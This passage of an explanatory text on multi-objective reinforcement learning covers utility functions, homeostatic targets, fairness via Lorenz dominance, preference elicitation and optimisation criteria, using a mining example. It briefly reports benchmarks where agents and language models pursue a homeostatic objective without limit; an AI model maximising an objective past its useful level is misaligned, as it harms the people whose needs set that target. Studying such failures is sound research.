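The smaller tonnage is an example of the *minimum*, min(V₁, …, Vₙ), which scores a result by its worst objective. It suits the alloy maker if disposal is free, and also a user who wants to treat several people equally. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) uses it because a weighted sum can leave one objective very low even when its weights look sensible, and the designer cannot foresee this without knowing which results are achievable. Weights can adapt the minimum to other proportions, such as min(V₁/2, V₂) for an alloy with two parts of the first mineral to one of the second. However, the minimum ignores every objective except the worst, so it ranks (4, 4) above (3.9, 50). *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis,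 Röpke and colleagues, 2024) warns that maximising the minimum often gives inefficient results.

The *augmented Tchebycheff function* suits a user who has an ideal result in mind and cares most about the largest shortfall from it. Let p be this ideal, the reference point, and let dᵢ = wᵢ|pᵢ − Vᵢ| be the weighted distance from it on objective i. Then

u(V) = −max(d₁, …, dₙ) − ε(d₁ + … + dₙ),

where ε is a small positive number. For C, with p = (10, 10), weights of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, both weighted distances are 3, so the utility is −3 − 0.01 × 6 = −3.06. The term with ε makes the function strictly monotone, but only up to the reference point. If p were (3, 3), C would score −0.51 and (3, 3) would score 0, because the function would count C's extra tonnes as errors. The designer must therefore set p at least as high as anything the agent can achieve. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Perny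 and Weng that every policy on the Pareto front is best for some choice of these weights. An engineer who tunes them can therefore reach compromises, such as C, that no weighted sum selects.

A *threshold function* may count the objectives that reach a required level tᵢ:

u(V) = the number of objectives with Vᵢ ≥ tᵢ.

Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, describe a commuter who wants to stay within a monthly travel budget and be on time at least 75% of the time. A threshold function is only weakly monotone, because doing better than the required level adds no utility. It is also very sensitive to that level. C meets both requirements if the company needs four tonnes of each mineral, but neither if it needs 4.1.

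Thresholds can also act as constraints. Roijers and colleagues explain that any policy that misses one then ranks below every policy that meets them all, however well it does otherwise. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) argues that advanced AI systems need such constraints, because usefulness should not make up for a failure of privacy, safety or truthfulness where these apply as constraints.

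*Nash social welfare*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the objectives:

u(V) = V₁ × V₂ × … × Vₙ.

A utility function that multiplies the objectives together describes a user who thinks in proportions, for whom doubling one objective makes up for halving another. Such a user is indifferent between (4, 4), (8, 2) and (2, 8), which all score 16. The choice of units doesn't affect the ranking, since measuring one objective in kilograms instead of tonnes multiplies every score by a thousand. The function is strictly monotone as long as all amounts are positive. If one objective is zero, the score is zero whatever the others are. With negative amounts, an improvement can lower the score, as when a change from (−4, −4) to (−3, −4) reduces it from 16 to 12.

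The *generalised Gini index* first sorts the values from smallest to largest, written v₍₁₎ ≤ v₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ v₍ₙ₎, and then takes a weighted sum with the largest weight on the smallest value:

u(V) = w₁v₍₁₎ + w₂v₍₂₎ + … + wₙv₍ₙ₎, where w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ.

The index assigns weights to ranks rather than to particular minerals. It suits a user who wants a high total but cares more about whichever objective has the lowest value. With equal weights it gives the ordinary average, and with all the weight on the smallest value it gives the minimum. It is strictly monotone if every weight is positive. Like the minimum, it compares the levels of different objectives, so it makes sense only if they share a meaningful scale.

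The table gives the scores of the three mining policies.

| Utility function | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 4 | Weak |
| Augmented Tchebycheff, reference point (10, 10) | −5.05 | −5.05 | −3.06 | Strict up to the reference point |
| Number of minerals reaching four tonnes | 1 | 1 | 2 | Weak |
| Nash social welfare | 0 | 0 | 16 | Strict for positive amounts |
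| Generalised Gini index, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | Strict |

C comes out best in every row, partly because of the chosen settings. With a threshold of five tonnes, A and B score 1 and C scores 0. With Gini weights of 0.55 and 0.45, A and B score 4.5 and C still scores 4. Some monotone functions even give unbalanced outcomes higher scores. For example, V₁² + V₂² is 100 for A and B but only 32 for C.

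### Objectives with a target

Many ordinary quantities have a best level, so more is not always better. A patient can take too much or too little of a drug, and a room can be too hot or too cold. Hayes and colleagues give an example from water management, in which people on the shores of a lake want its level to stay within a certain range, to avoid floods and to support recreation and the environment. Roijers and colleagues, however, consider strict monotonicity a minimal requirement, and find it hard to think of a function that violates it "without employing a highly unnatural notion of reward".

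Living things keep many internal variables near a best level, a process known as homeostasis. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (Pihlakas, 2025) argues that most or even all biological objectives work this way, and that an excess harms the very objective the agent was pursuing. This is a stronger claim than diminishing returns, under which the tenth glass of water is worth less than the first but still worth something. If thirst is homeostatic, the tenth glass may do harm.

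AI safety researchers have begun to test for this. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) presents eight main benchmark environments, which illustrate failures such as an agent maximising a homeostatic objective without limit. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports that on benchmarks of this type, language models also show systematic failures resembling runaway maximisation.

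If a designer wrongly treats a target objective as monotone, the best policy may be lost before the user ever sees it. Suppose the ideal level of a lake is 3 metres, and three policies for its dam give the following levels and amounts of electricity:

- Policy X: (2, 10)
- Policy Y: (3, 8)
- Policy Z: (6, 9)

If the designer counts a higher level as better, Z dominates Y. The designer then discards Y, the only policy that keeps the lake at its ideal level, and retains one that floods the shore.

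The designer can fix this by replacing the level with its negative distance from the target, −|level − 3|. The vectors become (−1, 10) for X, (0, 8) for Y and (−3, 9) for Z. X now dominates Z, so the designer discards Z, the option that floods. The user then chooses between X and Y, neither of which dominates the other.

Models of animal behaviour use a similar device. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines reward as a reduction in "drive", the distance between an animal's internal state and its target. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the reward for that step is Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁. Adding up the discounted rewards and collecting terms gives

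(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change its starting drive, D₀, so it maximises its return by minimising the discounted sum of later deviations. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) similarly proposes subtracting a penalty from a machine's task reward when variables such as available energy or thermal load leave their preferred ranges.

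To apply the repair, the designer must know a good deal about the user's preferences, starting with the target, which may vary. If boat owners want the lake at 5 metres and other residents want it at 3, distance from a single target can't serve both groups, so the designer needs a separate objective for each.

The designer also needs to know whether too much is as bad as too little. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) compares a distance that counts both surplus and shortfall with a one-sided version that counts only shortfall. Under the one-sided version, an agent that has eaten more than enough has no reason to make itself hungry again. If a surplus is useless but harmless, the original objective is already weakly monotone and does not need to be changed.

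Then there is the question of how quickly the harm grows. Pihlakas suggests squaring the distances:

u(V) = −w₁(V₁ − t₁)² − … − wₙ(Vₙ − tₙ)²,

where tᵢ is the target for objective i. With equal weights, one deviation of 4 then costs as much as four deviations of 2, so the agent attends to whatever is furthest from its target. This is usually sensible, since eating twice as much does not make up for having nothing to drink. But a target that the agent can never reach would demand all its attention, and Pihlakas accepts that a designer may have to abandon such an objective.

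Finally, the agent should calculate the distance from the target at every step and add up the results, because averaging the levels first can hide the deviations. If the target is 3 metres, a lake that spends half the year at 0 metres and half at 6 has an average level equal to the target, although it is always 3 metres off.

Roijers and colleagues' claim is thus good advice on how to define objectives, but designers can't safely assume it holds for the quantities they happen to measure. Most target objectives can be made monotone, but doing so requires information about the user's preferences that a designer who assumes only monotonicity may not have.

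### Fairness between objectives

Even when the user's utility function is monotone, that assumption lets the designer discard only dominated policies. Any policy on the Pareto front might be the user's favourite, because it maximises some augmented Tchebycheff function. If policies with values (0, 10.001) and (9, 10) are both available, the designer must keep both, although hardly anyone would want the first. Without any assumptions, as Roijers and colleagues note, the designer could not discard any policies. But some useful assumptions are stronger than monotonicity and weaker than linearity.

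One possible assumption is that the user prefers an even distribution across objectives. *Approximation of Lorenz-Optimal Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes* (Perny, Weng and colleagues, 2013) starts from the transfer principle, which economists use to compare distributions of income. If one objective is higher than another, moving part of the difference from the higher to the lower improves the result, provided the total stays the same. For example, (10, 10) is better than (14, 6) because it is the result of moving 4 from the first objective to the second.

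Together with monotonicity, the principle also ranks vectors with different totals. Perny and colleagues compare (11, 11) with (12, 9). A transfer of 1 turns (12, 9) into (11, 10), which is better, and (11, 11) is better still because it dominates (11, 10). There is a quicker test that avoids searching for such steps. Sort the values from smallest to largest and take running totals, which gives the Lorenz vector:

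L(V) = (v₍₁₎, v₍₁₎ + v₍₂₎, …, v₍₁₎ + … + v₍ₙ₎).

One vector Lorenz-dominates another if its Lorenz vector Pareto-dominates the other's. L(11, 11) = (11, 22) is larger in both entries than L(12, 9) = (9, 21), so (11, 11) Lorenz-dominates (12, 9). Perny and colleagues cite a theorem that Lorenz dominance ranks one vector above another only if some sequence of transfers and Pareto improvements leads from the worse to the better. Lorenz dominance therefore adds only the preference for equality to monotonicity.

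In the mining task, A and B both have the Lorenz vector (0, 10), while C has (4, 8). C is more equal but has a smaller total, so Lorenz dominance does not rank it against A or B. A site that yielded (5, 5) would have the Lorenz vector (5, 10) and would dominate all three.

Lorenz dominance can eliminate many more results than Pareto dominance. Perny and colleagues describe a chain of N choices that together divide 2^N − 1 points between two objectives in every possible way. With ten choices, there are 1,024 results, from (0, 1023) to (1023, 0), and none Pareto-dominates another. Only (511, 512) and (512, 511) survive Lorenz dominance. But in a variant where each extra point for the lower-scoring objective takes two points from the other, every transfer lowers the total, so Lorenz dominance eliminates nothing.

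Designers can also weaken the assumption. Michailidis and colleagues compare vectors by a mixture of the sorted values, σ(V), and the Lorenz vector:

λσ(V) + (1 − λ)L(V), with λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 0, this is Lorenz dominance. At λ = 1, the user merely regards the objectives as interchangeable, so (4, 2) beats (1, 3) because both of its sorted values, (2, 4), are higher than the corresponding values in (1, 3). Lowering λ can remove policies from the surviving set but never adds any. For example, (8, 0) and (5, 3) have the same total. At λ = 0.5, their mixed vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 6.5), so both survive. At λ = 0, their Lorenz vectors are (0, 8) and (3, 8), so (5, 3) dominates (8, 0).

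The generalised Gini index goes further towards a single answer, because it is a weighted sum of the entries of the Lorenz vector. For two objectives, with weights of 0.7 on the smaller value and 0.3 on the larger, it equals 0.4 times the smaller value plus 0.3 times the total.

Roijers and colleagues call fairness a strong assumption that applies less broadly than Pareto optimality. For example, a company has no reason to be fair to its minerals, because a tonne of gold is not interchangeable with a tonne of gravel. Hayes and colleagues make the similar point that objectives are not agents. The assumption is much more plausible when each objective measures how well a person or group does. Michailidis and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on transport planning for Xi'an and Amsterdam, where a network can serve some groups much better than others.

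### Concavity and limits on exchange rates

A designer may instead assume that utility is concave as well as monotone. This means that an average of two results is at least as good as the average of their utilities:

u(pV + (1 − p)V′) ≥ pu(V) + (1 − p)u(V′), for any p between 0 and 1.

Pihlakas notes that economists usually use concave utility functions for goods without a natural limit, such as money, and that people tend to prefer average results in all objectives to extreme results in a few. A contract for five tonnes does not fit a concave function, because the step that reaches five tonnes is worth more than the steps before it.

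Concavity helps the designer learn from the user's answers. Suppose a fourth site, D, yields (5, 5), the average of A and B. A company with a concave utility function cannot consider D worse than both. If the company says it prefers A to D, the designer can conclude that D is at least as good as B, so one answer ranks all three. Concavity also makes optimisation easier when the agent may choose actions at random, because any policy that is best among its neighbours is best overall.

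However, concavity alone does not let the designer discard any policy from the Pareto front, because the augmented Tchebycheff function is concave and, with suitable weights, can make any policy on the front optimal. Concavity can rule out policies if the user also regards the objectives as interchangeable. For example, the vector (5, 3) is five-eighths of (8, 0) plus three-eighths of (0, 8). Such a user values (8, 0) and (0, 8) equally, so concavity implies that (5, 3) is at least as good as either. The same reasoning works for every transfer, so a user who has a concave utility function and treats the objectives alike never prefers a policy to one that Lorenz-dominates it.

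Limits on exchange rates require neither a common scale nor a preference for equality. Suppose the company cannot name an exact rate, but is sure that a tonne of the first mineral is always worth between 0.8 and 1.25 tonnes of the second. Policy A produces six more tonnes of the first mineral than C and four fewer of the second. The six tonnes are worth at least 4.8 tonnes of the second mineral, so A is better than C. Policy B produces four fewer tonnes of the first mineral than C and six more of the second. The four tonnes are worth at most five tonnes of the second mineral, so B is also better than C. The designer can therefore discard C without knowing the utility function. The function can be nonlinear, as long as the rate stays within the limits at every level of both minerals.

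Wider limits on the rate rule out fewer options. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, A's six extra tonnes of the first mineral might be worth only three tonnes of the second, and the designer would have to keep C. These limits still rule out (0, 10.001) when (9, 10) is available, because nine tonnes of the first mineral are worth at least 4.5 tonnes of the second, and (0, 10.001) offers only one extra kilogram of the second.

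The designer must be sure that the limits hold everywhere. An extra tonne of whichever mineral the alloy maker has in surplus is worth nothing to it, so no such limits apply. If the designer imposed them anyway, the company would lose policy C, the only one of the three original policies that lets it make any alloy.

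## Working with a user whose utility function is unknown

Suppose the mining company will sell both minerals on an open market but has to train its agent before the prices are known. The designer knows that utility is a weighted sum, and the only unknown is w, the weight on the first mineral. Policy A is best if w is above 0.5 and B is best if it is below, so the designer can train both, ignore C, and pick one when the prices come out. Now suppose the company has not decided whether to sell the minerals, make an alloy from them or bid for a contract. The designer then doesn't know the form of the function either, and C may be best.

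When only the weights of a linear utility function are unknown, an outside source often supplies them later. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a transport authority that buys pollution credits and may be unable to recompute a complex plan every day at the latest price. It can instead compute a set of plans in advance, when it has more computing time, and use the current price to choose among them. If the user cannot state the form of the function itself, no outside source will supply it later. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a seriously ill patient who wants a high chance of a cure and few side effects, but cannot write down a formula that settles every trade-off between them. The patient therefore has to see the available treatments and choose.

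### Six scenarios

Hayes and colleagues distinguish six scenarios, three of which come from Roijers and colleagues. The scenarios differ in when the user's preferences become available and in whether the designer should prepare one policy or several.

| Scenario | Example | When preferences enter | Policies prepared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | Operators of a wind farm don't yet know what wear on the turbines will cost | After training, once someone can state the function | Several |
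| Decision support | People around a reservoir want different things from it | After training, when a council chooses | Several |
| Known utility function | A commuter has a fixed budget, arrival time and mode of transport | Before training | One |
| Interactive decision support | A traveller cannot say what comfort is worth | During training, through rankings of possible journeys | One |
| Dynamic utility function | Successive governments want different military equipment | Whenever preferences change | Several |
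| Review and adjust | A city finds that its traffic plan pollutes the air around a school | After training, and again at each review | Several |

The wind farm's operators eventually write down their utility function, but the council never states its own, which remains implicit in its choice. The commuter's utility function is known, but it may still be hard to optimise if it is non-linear.

The function can also be unknown for different reasons, which call for different remedies. The traveller can easily state limits on cost and time but struggles to put a number on comfort or reliability. It helps to show the traveller real alternatives, such as a direct train and a route with a change, and ask which is better.

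People around the reservoir disagree about how it should be run. Farmers want the operator to store water through winter and spring for the irrigation season, which raises the risk of flooding for people on the shore. Averaging everyone's weights may not produce a good compromise. Suppose the mining company has two owners, who put weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on the first mineral. At the average weight of 0.5, A and B each score 5 and C scores 4. But A is worth only 2 to one owner and B is worth 2 to the other, while C is worth 4 to both. The owners might well agree on C, even though each has a linear utility function.

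The operators of the wind farm may know exactly what they want, which is profit, and still not know how good a policy is. Turbines slow the wind for those behind them. Turning the front ones slightly out of the wind can raise the farm's total output but puts more stress on their components. Engineers don't understand well enough how storms, wakes and an unstable grid affect how long these components last. Measuring the wear might fill this gap, but asking the operators more questions won't.

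Military purchasing is hard because preferences change before the equipment arrives. A manufacturer may need a week to build a truck and more than ten years to build a submarine, so a government may order equipment that a later government, with other priorities, will use. Switching policies can bring financial penalties and extra training costs, so the best policy under the new preferences may depend on which policy the previous government was following.

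The city is missing an objective. It had treated pollution as one number until a map showed high levels around a school. No utility function could have prevented this. Suppose two traffic plans each produce 10 units of pollution, but one puts 2 of them near the school and the other puts 6 there. Both plans have the same value on the only pollution objective, so every function of that value ranks them equally. The city has to split the objective in two and train again.

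### Using a single reward anyway

An engineer might still prefer to adjust a single reward by trial and error. In *Reward is enough*, the best-known defence of single rewards, Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of a reward. For example, a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness must learn to recognise dirty utensils, handle them and persuade children to make less mess.

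Silver and colleagues' best argument here is that the user need not supply a formula. A single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and it can also come from a person, through a thumbs-up, a questionnaire or a spoken comment. A mining company that recognises a good result only on seeing it could give a thumbs-up to runs that end at (4, 4) and none to runs that end at (10, 0), which would express a non-linear preference about single runs without anyone writing it down. Silver and colleagues also argue that researchers should work on the general problem of maximising reward, because solutions to special cases, in which they include multi-objective learning, do not usually generalise.

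Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that vector rewards are more general than single rewards, because a single reward is a vector with one component. A method for vectors therefore also handles single rewards, but a method for single rewards does not handle vectors with several components. They also repeat the standard objection that a weighted combination can miss good compromises, as it misses C.

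Their stronger argument is that an agent that has observed only a single combined reward has no basis for adapting when the user's priorities shift. Suppose the company's weights are 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent has recorded a reward of 4 for some policy. The tonnages could have been (4, 4) or (1, 11). If the weights swap, the first is still worth 4 but the second is worth 8, and the agent can't tell which it has. An agent that recorded the tonnages can immediately recalculate the reward with the new weights.

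Vamplew and colleagues add that people who specify rewards are unlikely to get them right on the first try, and that engineers are usually neither ethicists nor lawyers. They therefore propose a cycle of review and adjustment. Keeping the objectives separate helps the reviewer see what to adjust. If the agent chose a bad trade-off, the reviewer selects another policy. If the agent misjudged the consequences, it needs more training. If an objective was missing, the designer must change the model.

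Hayes and colleagues give the example of a robot that breaks a vase. If the owner asks why it did not swerve, an agent with a single reward can report only that swerving would have lowered its value by, say, 3.451. An agent with separate objectives can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then judge whether the agent's estimate or its priorities were wrong.

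In one reported case, two groups of engineers worked on making a clutch engage quickly and smoothly. The first group used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the first group's. This is only one case, but it shows the risk of stopping as soon as the behaviour looks acceptable.

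The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues mainly ask whether maximising a reward produces intelligent abilities, and they suggest that many rewards would suffice, even one for collecting round pebbles. A designer working for a particular user cares a great deal about which reward is maximised. Silver and colleagues distinguish their hypothesis from Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that a single reward can represent every goal.

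Later work specifies when Sutton's hypothesis holds. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, given four assumptions about how to interpret it, the hypothesis holds for Markovian rewards if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly concludes that adding up rewards is sufficient only if preferences satisfy an additivity axiom as well as the usual axioms of expected utility. Otherwise, the agent may also need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. So a single reward can be enough for some users, but the designer cannot tell which ones without learning about their preferences.

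### Three questions for the user

The designer can start by asking for the user's exchange rates at two very different points. For example, how much more of the second mineral would make up for losing half a tonne of the first if the company had (9, 1), and how much if it had (1, 9)? A user with a linear utility function gives the same answer both times.

The designer can next use the earlier test of additive independence and ask the company to choose between two lotteries. The first gives (10, 10) or (0, 0) with equal probability, and the second gives (10, 0) or (0, 10) with equal probability. A user with a linear utility function is indifferent between them. The designer should make clear that the chosen lottery will be run only once, so the company cannot pool the results of many runs.

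Neither question is enough alone, as the answers of four different users show.

| Utility function | Compensation at (9, 1) | Compensation at (1, 9) | Preferred coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6V₁ + 0.4V₂ | 0.75 | 0.75 | Indifferent |
| V₁ × V₂ | 0.06 | 9 | (10, 10) or (0, 0) |
| √V₁ + √V₂ | 0.18 | 1.84 | Indifferent |
| √(V₁ + V₂) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (10, 0) or (0, 10) |

The user whose utility is √V₁ + √V₂ passes the coin-toss test, although their exchange rate between the objectives varies widely. The user whose utility is √(V₁ + V₂) has a constant exchange rate but dislikes risk.

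A user who passed both tests at every level would have to be linear. If exchange rates are constant, utility depends only on the weighted total, so it has the form g(w · V) for some increasing function g. Let a and b be the amounts that the two minerals contribute to this total. Indifference between the coin tosses then means that

g(a + b) + g(0) = g(a) + g(b), or g(a + b) − g(a) = g(b) − g(0).

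Adding the contribution b to a therefore increases utility by as much as adding it to zero. If this holds for all a and b, g is a straight line.

In practice, the designer can ask about only a few levels and should choose them with care. The buyer described earlier pays one unit per tonne and a bonus of 3 for at least four tonnes of each mineral. At both (9, 1) and (1, 9), the company's exchange rate between the minerals is one to one. But at (4, 4), losing half a tonne of the first mineral also loses the bonus, and the company would need 3.5 more tonnes of the second to make up for it. It is therefore worth asking about contracts, legal limits and storage capacity, which may set such thresholds, and then testing the rate near them.

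The last question is whether the user would ever turn down an extra unit of one objective if the others stayed the same. This question should cover the highest levels the agent can reach. People who want a lake at 3 metres welcome more water when the level is 2 metres, so asking only about low levels would not reveal that their utility is not monotone.

If the user would refuse more of some objective, the designer has to redefine that objective before relying on positive weights or the Pareto front. If the user would never refuse, but the exchange rate varies or the user doesn't find the coin tosses equally good, the designer can assume monotonicity but not linearity. A weighted sum is reasonable only if the answers to all three questions support it. Small inconsistencies are acceptable because people can't state exchange rates exactly, so a user who answers 0.7 at one point and 0.8 at another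 may still have a utility function that is linear for practical purposes.

### Contradictions in a linear model

The designer can also test linearity with ordinary choices between policies, which need no gambles or exchange rates. Suppose the company says it prefers C to both A and B. As shown earlier, a weighted sum fits the preference for C over A only if w is at most 0.4, and the preference for C over B only if w is at least 0.6. No weight satisfies both, so either the linear model or one of the answers is wrong. A designer who just fits the best available weight might never notice this conflict. At a compromise of w = 0.5, the fitted model would recommend A or B, both of which the company has just rejected.

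With more objectives and more answers, a computer can make the same check. Each time the user prefers V to V′, the weights must satisfy w · (V − V′) ≥ 0. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all these conditions or shows that none exist. Sometimes the designer can see the contradiction directly, because no weighted sum can explain a choice if an average of the rejected vectors is higher than the chosen one in every objective. For example, the average of A and B is higher than C in every objective, so no weighted sum can explain choosing C over both A and B.

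One careless answer can produce the same contradiction, so the designer should improve the rejected options and ask again. If the company still prefers C to both (12, 0) and (0, 12), w would have to be at most one third and at least two thirds, and carelessness becomes a less likely explanation.

If the user's answers don't contradict the linear model, that proves much less. An alloy maker who compares only A with B is indifferent, because neither lets it make any alloy, and this answer fits w = 0.5 perfectly. To discover that the model is wrong, the designer must also ask about a compromise such as C, even though a linear model implies that nobody would want it.

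### Learning utility from comparisons

If the designer doesn't specify a formula for the utility function, the computer can estimate the function from the user's choices. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers et al., 2018) presents a system that does this for users choosing among policies that an agent has already found. The system asks users to compare policies rather than score them, because people find comparisons easier and tend to make them more consistently over time.

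The system represents the unknown function as a Gaussian process. This is a statistical model that gives an estimate of utility for every value vector, together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. It normally assumes that similar vectors have similar utilities, but it does not fix the shape of the function in advance. The system also allows for mistakes. It assumes that the user compares u(V) + ε with u(V′) + ε′, where ε and ε′ are random errors with standard deviation σ. The probability that the user picks V is then

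P(V preferred to V′) = Φ((u(V) − u(V′)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If V is better by exactly σ, the user picks it about 76% of the time. Contradictory answers are thus possible under the model, and the system keeps them in its data.

After each answer, the system updates its estimates and next shows the policy with the highest expected improvement over the best so far. This favours policies whose estimated utility is high or still uncertain. The system shows only policies that the agent can achieve, to avoid giving the user false hopes.

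Zintgraf and colleagues build monotonicity into their system in two ways. First, before the user has answered anything, the system assumes a weighted sum with equal weights. Second, each time it selects a policy, it adds two comparisons that the user never sees, ranking the policy above a vector with the worst possible value in every objective and below a vector with the best. In the mining task, the system would rank C above (0, 0) and below (10, 10).

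They tested both devices on simulated users with five objectives, averaging over 100 runs. Both helped at first, but a system that kept the weighted sum as its starting point throughout eventually did worse than one that had never used it. The system did best when it dropped the weighted sum after five questions and kept adding the invisible comparisons. A linear function can therefore be a useful first guess even for a user whose utility function is non-linear, if the system drops it once it has some data.

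The simulated utility functions were non-linear but additive, each a weighted sum of curves that depended on one objective each. The experiments therefore do not show how well the system would learn the preferences of someone like the alloy maker, for whom the objectives interact. The invisible comparisons enforce monotonicity only loosely, because they place (4, 4) and (4, 6) between the extremes but don't require (4, 6) to be at least as good as (4, 4).

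*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) describes a more constrained method, in which the model also receives artificial evidence that utility does not fall as each objective rises. This constrains the slope of the utility function at chosen points. According to the paper, however, a model as flexible as a Gaussian process may need more answers from the user than one with a fixed formula.

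The usual way to elicit preferences is to have the user compare the current favourite with one new option at a time. If the user prefers C to A and then C to B, these answers don't show whether A is better than B. Zintgraf and colleagues instead asked users to place each new option in a ranked list, which gives a complete order. In tests with simulated users, ranking led to better policies with fewer questions than pairwise comparison.

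The advantage was less clear with real people. In an online study with 50 responses, participants judged job offers by salary, days of home working and length of probation, following a written description of someone's preferences. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking questions, and the methods led to jobs of similar utility. Participants most often chose ranking as their favourite, although slightly more of them found it too much effort.

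Zintgraf and colleagues then tried the system with two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam. A simulator had tested 256 settings for a busy area on 11 objectives, such as delays and queues in different directions. Removing the dominated settings left 75. With ranking, the experts looked at 8 and 12 settings and ended with the same one. With pairwise questions, they looked at 22 and 20 and ended with different ones. Both experts preferred ranking, but the test can't show that ranking leads to better choices, because it had only two participants and nobody knew their true utilities.

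Other systems ask for preferences while the agent is still learning. In the master's thesis *Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), the user picked a favourite from the current policies in each round. The algorithm then searched only for policies that improved on it, though the user could return to an older one. With simulated users, this was faster than a method without user input when preferences strongly favoured one objective. But the search sometimes got stuck near a policy that was only locally best, and an early choice can narrow the search before the user has seen the alternatives.

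### Users who decline to choose

All of these methods assume that the user can rank any two options. But some users may refuse to say whether A is better than C, even though they don't consider the two equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis rules out such preferences from the start.

The problem also arises in preference-based reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a reward from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. The usual model, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each run a single utility. If the first run's utility exceeds the second's by δ, a person prefers the first with probability 1 / (1 + e^−δ). When people can't decide, researchers commonly discard the comparison.

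Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat such a comparison as evidence that objectives conflict. In their version, an expert can answer that the first run is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good or that they are incomparable. Each run has a vector of d utilities, one per objective, and δ is now the difference between two such vectors. Each answer gets a score:

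- First better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d) / 2
- Equally good: α
- Incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ₁, …, δ_d) + β

The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its score. The numbers α and β describe how readily the expert calls runs equal or incomparable, and γ measures sensitivity to conflict.

For example, let each mineral's utility be its tonnage, with α = 0.1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5. For A against C, the differences are 6 and −4, and the expert answers "incomparable" with about 89% probability and prefers A with about 7%. For (6, 6) against C, both differences are 2, and the expert prefers (6, 6) with about 77% probability.

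Zintgraf and colleagues start with a known value vector for each policy and learn how the user trades off the objectives. Drago and colleagues instead try to recover the reward vector itself from an expert who does not trade off the objectives.

Their guarantees assume that the designer knows how many objectives there are, that each objective is a weighted sum of known features of the run, and that the weights and features stay within known bounds. Identifying the rewards also requires comparisons with at least k(k + 1)/2 distinct differences between runs, where k is the number of features.

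If the computer finds the best-fitting model, the bound on the error in its predicted answers shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, so quadrupling N halves the bound. But finding the best fit is hard. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for very large and very small differences leads to a convex optimisation problem, in which any local optimum is also the best overall. Roughly, this is because differences of (10, −10) and (−10, 10) should both make "incomparable" the most likely answer, while the point halfway between them, (0, 0), should make "equally good" the most likely.

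Stopping at a local optimum may add an error that more data does not remove. The bound on this error grows with the share of incomparable answers. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that avoids this by solving a finite number of convex problems. They leave the case of three objectives open.

A model can predict every answer correctly without recovering the objectives. The answers always determine the sum of the utilities. With two objectives, they also determine the individual rewards, except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many reward vectors produce the same answers.

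The designer can trust the policy with the highest sum of utilities, because it is the same under the learned rewards as under the true ones. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighted sum of the learned rewards is also best for some weighted sum of the true ones, but the designer may find only part of the true front. With three objectives, some of the policies found may be only approximately Pareto optimal, and Drago and colleagues describe their guarantees as vacuous for more than three. Because the search uses weighted sums, it would also miss C if the company cannot choose between A and B at random. A company that calls A and B incomparable gives the designer no information about which it would rather run.

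## Deciding whether utility depends on the average, on each run or on each step

Until now, the utility function has applied to a policy's value vector, which is its average result over many runs. A designer could instead apply it to the result of each run, or to the reward vector of each step. Mertens and colleagues set out the three options, which researchers call optimisation criteria:

- **Scalarised expected returns (SER):** u(E[G]). Average the return vectors of many runs, then apply the utility function to the average.
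- **Expected scalarised returns (ESR):** E[u(G)]. Apply the utility function to the return vector of each run, then average the utilities.
- **Returns of scalarised rewards (RSR):** E[u(r₀) + γu(r₁) + γ²u(r₂) + …]. Apply the utility function to the reward vector of each step, then add up the discounted utilities and average over runs.

For a weighted sum, all three are equal because, as shown earlier, the weights can move inside both the average over runs and the sum over steps:

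w · E[G] = E[w · G] = E[w · r₀ + γ(w · r₁) + γ²(w · r₂) + …].

A designer who assumes only that utility is monotone has to choose whether it depends on the average, on each run or on each step, because the best policy may be different under each. Assuming linear utility makes this choice unnecessary.

In the earlier mining example, where the company's utility is the smaller tonnage, a coin toss between A and B scores 5 if the company applies that utility to its average output (SER) and 0 if it applies it to each run (ESR). Policy C scores 4 under both, so the coin toss is better under SER and C is better under ESR.

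These runs have only one step, so RSR gives the same scores as ESR. To distinguish all three criteria, suppose the company operates for two steps and loses one tonne of output if it moves the equipment between sites.

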